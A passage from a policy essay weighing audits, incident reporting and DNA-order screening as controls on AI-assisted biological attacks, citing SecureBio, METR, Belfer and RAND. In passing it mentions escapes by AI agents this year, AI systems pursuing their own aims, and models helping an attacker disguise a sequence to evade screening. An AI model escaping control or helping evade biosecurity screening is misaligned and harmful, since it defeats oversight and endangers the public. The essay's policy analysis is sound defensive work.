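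SecureBio proposes three ways to strengthen this approach. First, the US government would require an independent biological evaluation of every model it buys or deploys, and developers that submitted to testing and fixed the problems found would get some protection from lawsuits. Second, evaluators would use standard tests with identical settings. Third, developers would have to verify users before giving them advanced biological capabilities. Companies often set the scope of outside tests, and nothing obliges them to act on the results. The first proposal addresses this weakness but would not cover models the government neither buys nor deploys.

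Timing is the main weakness of audits. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a yearly audit could produce a report on a model that customers no longer use. Experts at a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly said that testing lags behind the models. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR prefers regular assessments of a whole company to a check of one model at release. METR was writing about AI systems that pursue their own aims, but regular company-wide assessments also suit biological risks, because filters and monitoring teams outlast any one model.

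The case for relying mainly on reporting is that real users find failures nobody thought to test. In the invented case, no red-teamer tried the mobile app, and one report led a competitor to find the same fault. Reports also cost far less than audits and don't require every company to have a team of biologists, who are scarce. But reporting works only if companies must report confirmed attempts and serious safeguard failures. Current laws require reports only after injuries, and Fischer and Presta judge that none of this year's escapes by AI agents clearly met the state definitions. Even under a broader duty, what companies report would depend on how hard they look.

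Controls outside AI work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA. Screening means that the supplier compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. It would apply equally to users of open models and to patient attackers whom no developer noticed. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a letter asking the US government to make screening mandatory, according to Hindustan Times. Their interest in moving part of the burden to DNA suppliers doesn't make the argument wrong.

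Screening also has gaps. It would not have stopped the Gujarat doctor, who allegedly tried to get ricin from castor beans. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without placing an order. AI may also help an attacker disguise a sequence, which is why SecureBio tests models on evading screening. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers the biological risks of general-purpose models and DNA screening in chapter 3A. Its summary, by Sherwood-Randall, recommends addressing two of these gaps by having suppliers screen for what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, and by requiring sellers of benchtop machines to check their customers.

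In addition to screening, the Belfer report would require AI companies to evaluate models for biological risks before release, monitor misuse and report incidents, with a federal body such as CAISI setting the standards. Companies that commissioned independent audits could earn tax credits, preference in government contracts or protection from liability. This combination is sensible, provided that companies get liability protection only if they fix the faults an audit finds.

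RAND's strategy of August 2026 also combines controls. Steph Guerra, its lead author, said in a RAND podcast (2026) that it has nine measures because an attacker might get around any one of them. Hindustan Times divides the strategy into restricting access, screening materials, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. The strategy concerns events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it favours measures against contagious agents. A government more worried about poisonings would put relatively more effort into monitoring and police referrals.

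For contagious agents, mandatory screening of DNA orders is the best next step, because it covers people who use open models or go unnoticed, whom all three AI tools miss. It also depends much less on agreement about what a model can do. Audits should follow, starting with the monitoring systems, since poor monitoring makes every incident count unreliable. Until Congress makes screening compulsory, an attacker turned away by one supplier can look for another that doesn't check.
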